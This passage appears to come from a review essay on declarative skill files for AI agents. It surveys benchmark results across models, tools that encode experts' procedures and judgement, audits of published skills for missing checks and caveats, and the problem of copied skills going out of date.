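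But Bek and colleagues warn against using these gains to rank models, and they don't conclude which model benefits most. They corrected a scheduling fault that had lowered GPT-5.4's score and marking rules that had penalised wordy models. After that, the six best scores with skills were within 0.10 of each other and didn't follow the models' general strength. GPT-4.1 had the largest gain in the first harness, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest in the second, Hermes.

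The last three models in the table failed at a more basic level. Phi-4 and Grok-4 kept running out of turns, while GLM-5.1 sent malformed requests in 37.9% of its tool calls when it had skills. Yet in Hermes, GLM-5.1 scored 0.779 with skills, second only to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its trouble in the main study was evidently with how the main study's harness calls tools rather than with finance.

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* also found that agents need a minimum level of ability to benefit from skill files. Small open models often repeated an identical tool call until they reached the step limit, as Gemma-4 did in most of its runs, and skill files didn't make them usable. Among the stronger models, the files improved compliance only for Claude Haiku 4.5, which sometimes changed records before verifying the person's identity. The paper describes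 a "capability window" in which a model is good enough to act but still unreliable about the order of steps. Only one model fell within this window, so its width is uncertain.

### Can a file carry an expert's judgement?

Kassis (2026), in *mimeo*, tested this by giving an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 skill files about four experts. The mimeo program gathers a named person's essays, talks and interviews, groups the recurring ideas, checks quotations against the sources and writes a skill file. The file for the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for example, includes the principle of building a system from scratch to understand it.

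The files clearly supplied knowledge. On 20 questions about obscure statements by the experts, the agent answered all 20 with the files and at most 10 without any source material. An ordinary keyword search over the same sources led to 15 to 17 correct answers, so much of the benefit came from having the text at all. (Kassis also wrote the questions from the same sources as the files, which favours the files.)

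Kassis uses "taste" for the judgement that a fact-finding test does not measure, such as what to notice, which problem is worth pursuing and when to stop. The agent scored 94–100% on 16 new scenarios that required applying an expert's principles, in every condition, including with no file. It also found 94–97% of the faults planted in engineering tasks in every condition. The tests were too easy to show whether the files improved the agent's decisions, and Kassis considers the question unresolved. A harder test would use decisions where the expert disagrees with the model's usual answer.

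Even a successful test of this kind would cover only what experts have said in public. To learn the rest, Kassis suggests interviewing experts about particular past cases, or having an agent observe them at work for months and ask about their decisions while the details are fresh.

### Turning one researcher's routine into a tool

Adamidis and colleagues did interview an expert, though about her procedure rather than past cases. Each of their 30 questions to the doctoral student covered one decision in the photoluminescence analysis. The seven answers that contradicted the first version of the tool include these:

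| Decision | First version of the tool | The researcher's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength range | Same at every laser power | Wider at high power, narrower at low power |
| Acceptable fit | R² of at least 0.95 | About 0.90, judged by eye |
| Peak intensity | Area under the fitted curve | Height of the peak |
| Power law | One fit for all powers | Two fits, split where the emission saturates |
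| Outlying points | Removed | Kept |

(R² is the share of the variation in the data that the fitted curve explains.)

Choices such as whether to measure a peak's intensity by its height or its area can change the result. Suppose the height grows in proportion to the laser power P, while the width grows as P⁰·¹. The area is proportional to height times width, so it grows as P¹·¹. The same spectra then give an exponent of 1.0 for height or 1.1 for area.

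She had refined these details over four years, but nobody had written them down. She could state them when asked, so they belong to Collins's first kind. This is good evidence against assuming that undocumented expertise can't be put into words, when often nobody has asked the expert to explain it.

Feigenbaum's bottleneck remains, but it now comes later in the process. Adamidis and colleagues estimate that a new tool takes at most three half-hour interviews and about an hour of programming. Most of the work comes afterwards, when the researcher runs the tool on real data and finds what is wrong. A second tool, for electron microscope images, went from interview to working version in about a day. The team writes the skill file last, after watching where the model goes wrong, and considers a bad skill file worse than none.

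The tool captures only part of the researcher's judgement. She accepts a fit by looking at the curve on top of the data, but the team replaced this with a cut-off of 0.85, which can't detect a misplaced shoulder that she would spot at once. She can also check the finished analysis in minutes because she knows what a correct answer looks like. A newcomer with the same tool would get the same numbers but couldn't check them the same way.

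### What authors put into published skills

Most skills don't come from interviews like these. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) collected more than 40,000 skills from the skills.sh registry and from software projects on GitHub. They read 180 closely, ten from each of 18 areas of software engineering.

| Content | Share of the 180 skills |
|---|---|
| When to use the skill | 100% |
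| How to use tools and scripts | 76% |
| Order of steps, including branches | 68% |
| How to handle failures | 50% |
| What the agent must not do | 45% |
| How to check the output | 33% |

The typical skill therefore gives better guidance on carrying out a task than on judging the result. In *From Anatomy to Smells*, Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026) looked for what skill writers leave out. They gathered advice from 29 online guides to writing skills and defined 26 faults as departures from that advice. They labelled 53 popular skills by hand, then used a language model and some simple scripts to check all 238 in their sample.

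| Fault | By hand (53 skills) | Automatic (238 skills) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to discourage skipping required steps | 98% | 94% |
| No step for checking the output | 81% | 69% |
| No way to ask a person for feedback | 72% | 77% |
| Common caveats missing | 57% | 71% |
| No guard against unsuitable tasks | 53% | 67% |

All but one of the 238 skills had at least one fault, and the average skill had 10.5. The skills are better than those counts make them look. There are 26 possible faults, and a good skill for running one command could have several. The guides contain opinions, and Hong and colleagues didn't measure whether agents do worse with faulty skills. The automatic detector also makes mistakes. Its F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms, is 0.78 out of 1.

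The finding about output checks is more solid because the two studies found similar rates. Gao and colleagues found such checks in a third of skills, and Hong and colleagues found them in roughly a fifth to a third. Gao and colleagues also found some interaction with the user in 63% of the skills they read. That figure covers any instruction to interact with the user, such as getting permission before deleting a branch, which is much less than asking an expert whether the method is right. The two studies therefore disagree less about human involvement than they seem to.

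### What the Scientific Agent Skills library checks

Kassis and colleagues are unusually open about the limits of their library of 163 research skills. They usually start with a language model's draft, review it by hand, and test the basic workflow if they have the necessary software. Some of the skills explain how to use a software package, search a database or operate laboratory equipment. Others cover methods, such as designing a study or choosing a statistical test. Kassis and colleagues consider these the hardest to evaluate because they are the least like looking something up.

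| Check | Skills covered |
|---|---|
| Header follows the format | 163 |
| Scripts can be read as valid code | All 105 with scripts |
| Skill has its own set of tests | All 105 with scripts |
| Tests run automatically on relevant proposed changes | 20 |
| Scientific procedure is correct | None |

The remaining 85 sets of tests need software that the automatic system lacks. Maintainers are supposed to run them before each release, but the repository doesn't record whether they do. People review the scientific content, but unevenly, because outside contributors wrote some of the skills.

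Warnings can also fail to reach the agent. The library's front page describes whole categories, such as medical imaging, as unsuitable for clinical decisions, but the agent loads the individual skill, not the front page. Kassis and colleagues could confirm an explicit limit on use in only 10 of the 163 instruction files. These limits are at least concentrated where a mistake could hurt someone, since five of the 10 files are among the nine clinical and regulatory skills.

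The library also relies on its users' expertise. The first rule in its prompting guide is to name the skills you want, and the typical worked example names ten. A user who can pick the right ten from 163 already knows a good deal about how to do the analysis.

### Cases outside the procedure

An agent can in principle abandon a written procedure that doesn't suit its task. Li and colleagues trace the harm they found on SkillsBench to a common flaw in the skills, which prescribe one correct procedure without specifying when it stops applying or what to do instead. GPT-5.5, a stronger model than DeepSeek, supplied that judgement itself and abandoned the procedure in one run of the exam-scheduling task on which DeepSeek ran out of time.

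The weaker models' losses in Liu and colleagues' 34,000-skill study were small enough to be chance, so they are weak support for the study's conclusion that stronger models are better at ignoring irrelevant skills.

Fixed code doesn't leave the agent this freedom. The electron microscope tool contains the calibration of one microscope, and Adamidis and colleagues note that another of the same model would need different values. If someone uses the tool on images from a second microscope whose pixels each cover 5% more of the sample, every spacing will come out about 5% too small. The tool will still accept the request because it checks only the request's form. A check on the instrument's serial number would catch this, but only if the tool's author thought to add one.

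Adamidis and colleagues accept that their approach offers little for exploratory work, in which the researcher hasn't yet settled on a procedure. This seriously limits the idea that the model hardly matters. Someone has to decide whether the routine procedure still applies to an unusual sample, and if the researcher leaves that decision to the agent, the choice of model matters.

### Who notices that a skill is out of date?

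Projects often don't maintain the skills they copy. Gao and colleagues found 2,462 software-engineering skills that projects had apparently copied from the registry, three-quarters of them almost word for word. The projects never changed 53% of the copies, and 40% of those unchanged copies missed a later update to the original. The skill format was less than seven months old when the study ended, so the copies had had little time to become outdated.

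A missed update may be trivial, and some copies that did change had good local reasons to differ from the original, but the agent will have trouble telling which differences matter. If a software library has renamed a function, the program crashes and a capable agent can look up the new name, but if a field has revised its reporting standard or reference data, the old procedure still runs and the output looks normal. Gao and colleagues point out that a person may notice stale instructions and work around them, whereas an agent acts on them.

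Kassis and colleagues note that fixing a skill's version records which instructions the agent had, but not whether they were still right. At least one of their skills, on validating laboratory methods, also includes the date of its last review. A harness could warn the user when that date is too old, but someone who knows the field would still have to review the skill.

Files about people also go out of date. Kassis warns that a profile can preserve an opinion its subject has since given up, or turn a remark that applied only in certain circumstances into a general rule. The people profiled currently have no way to correct their profiles.

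The photoluminescence tool is in a better position because its expert still uses it. She ran more than 60 sessions in about six months, and the researchers who use the team's tools report errors so they can be corrected. If she changes her method or leaves the laboratory, the tool will keep producing her old analysis until someone else knows enough to question it.
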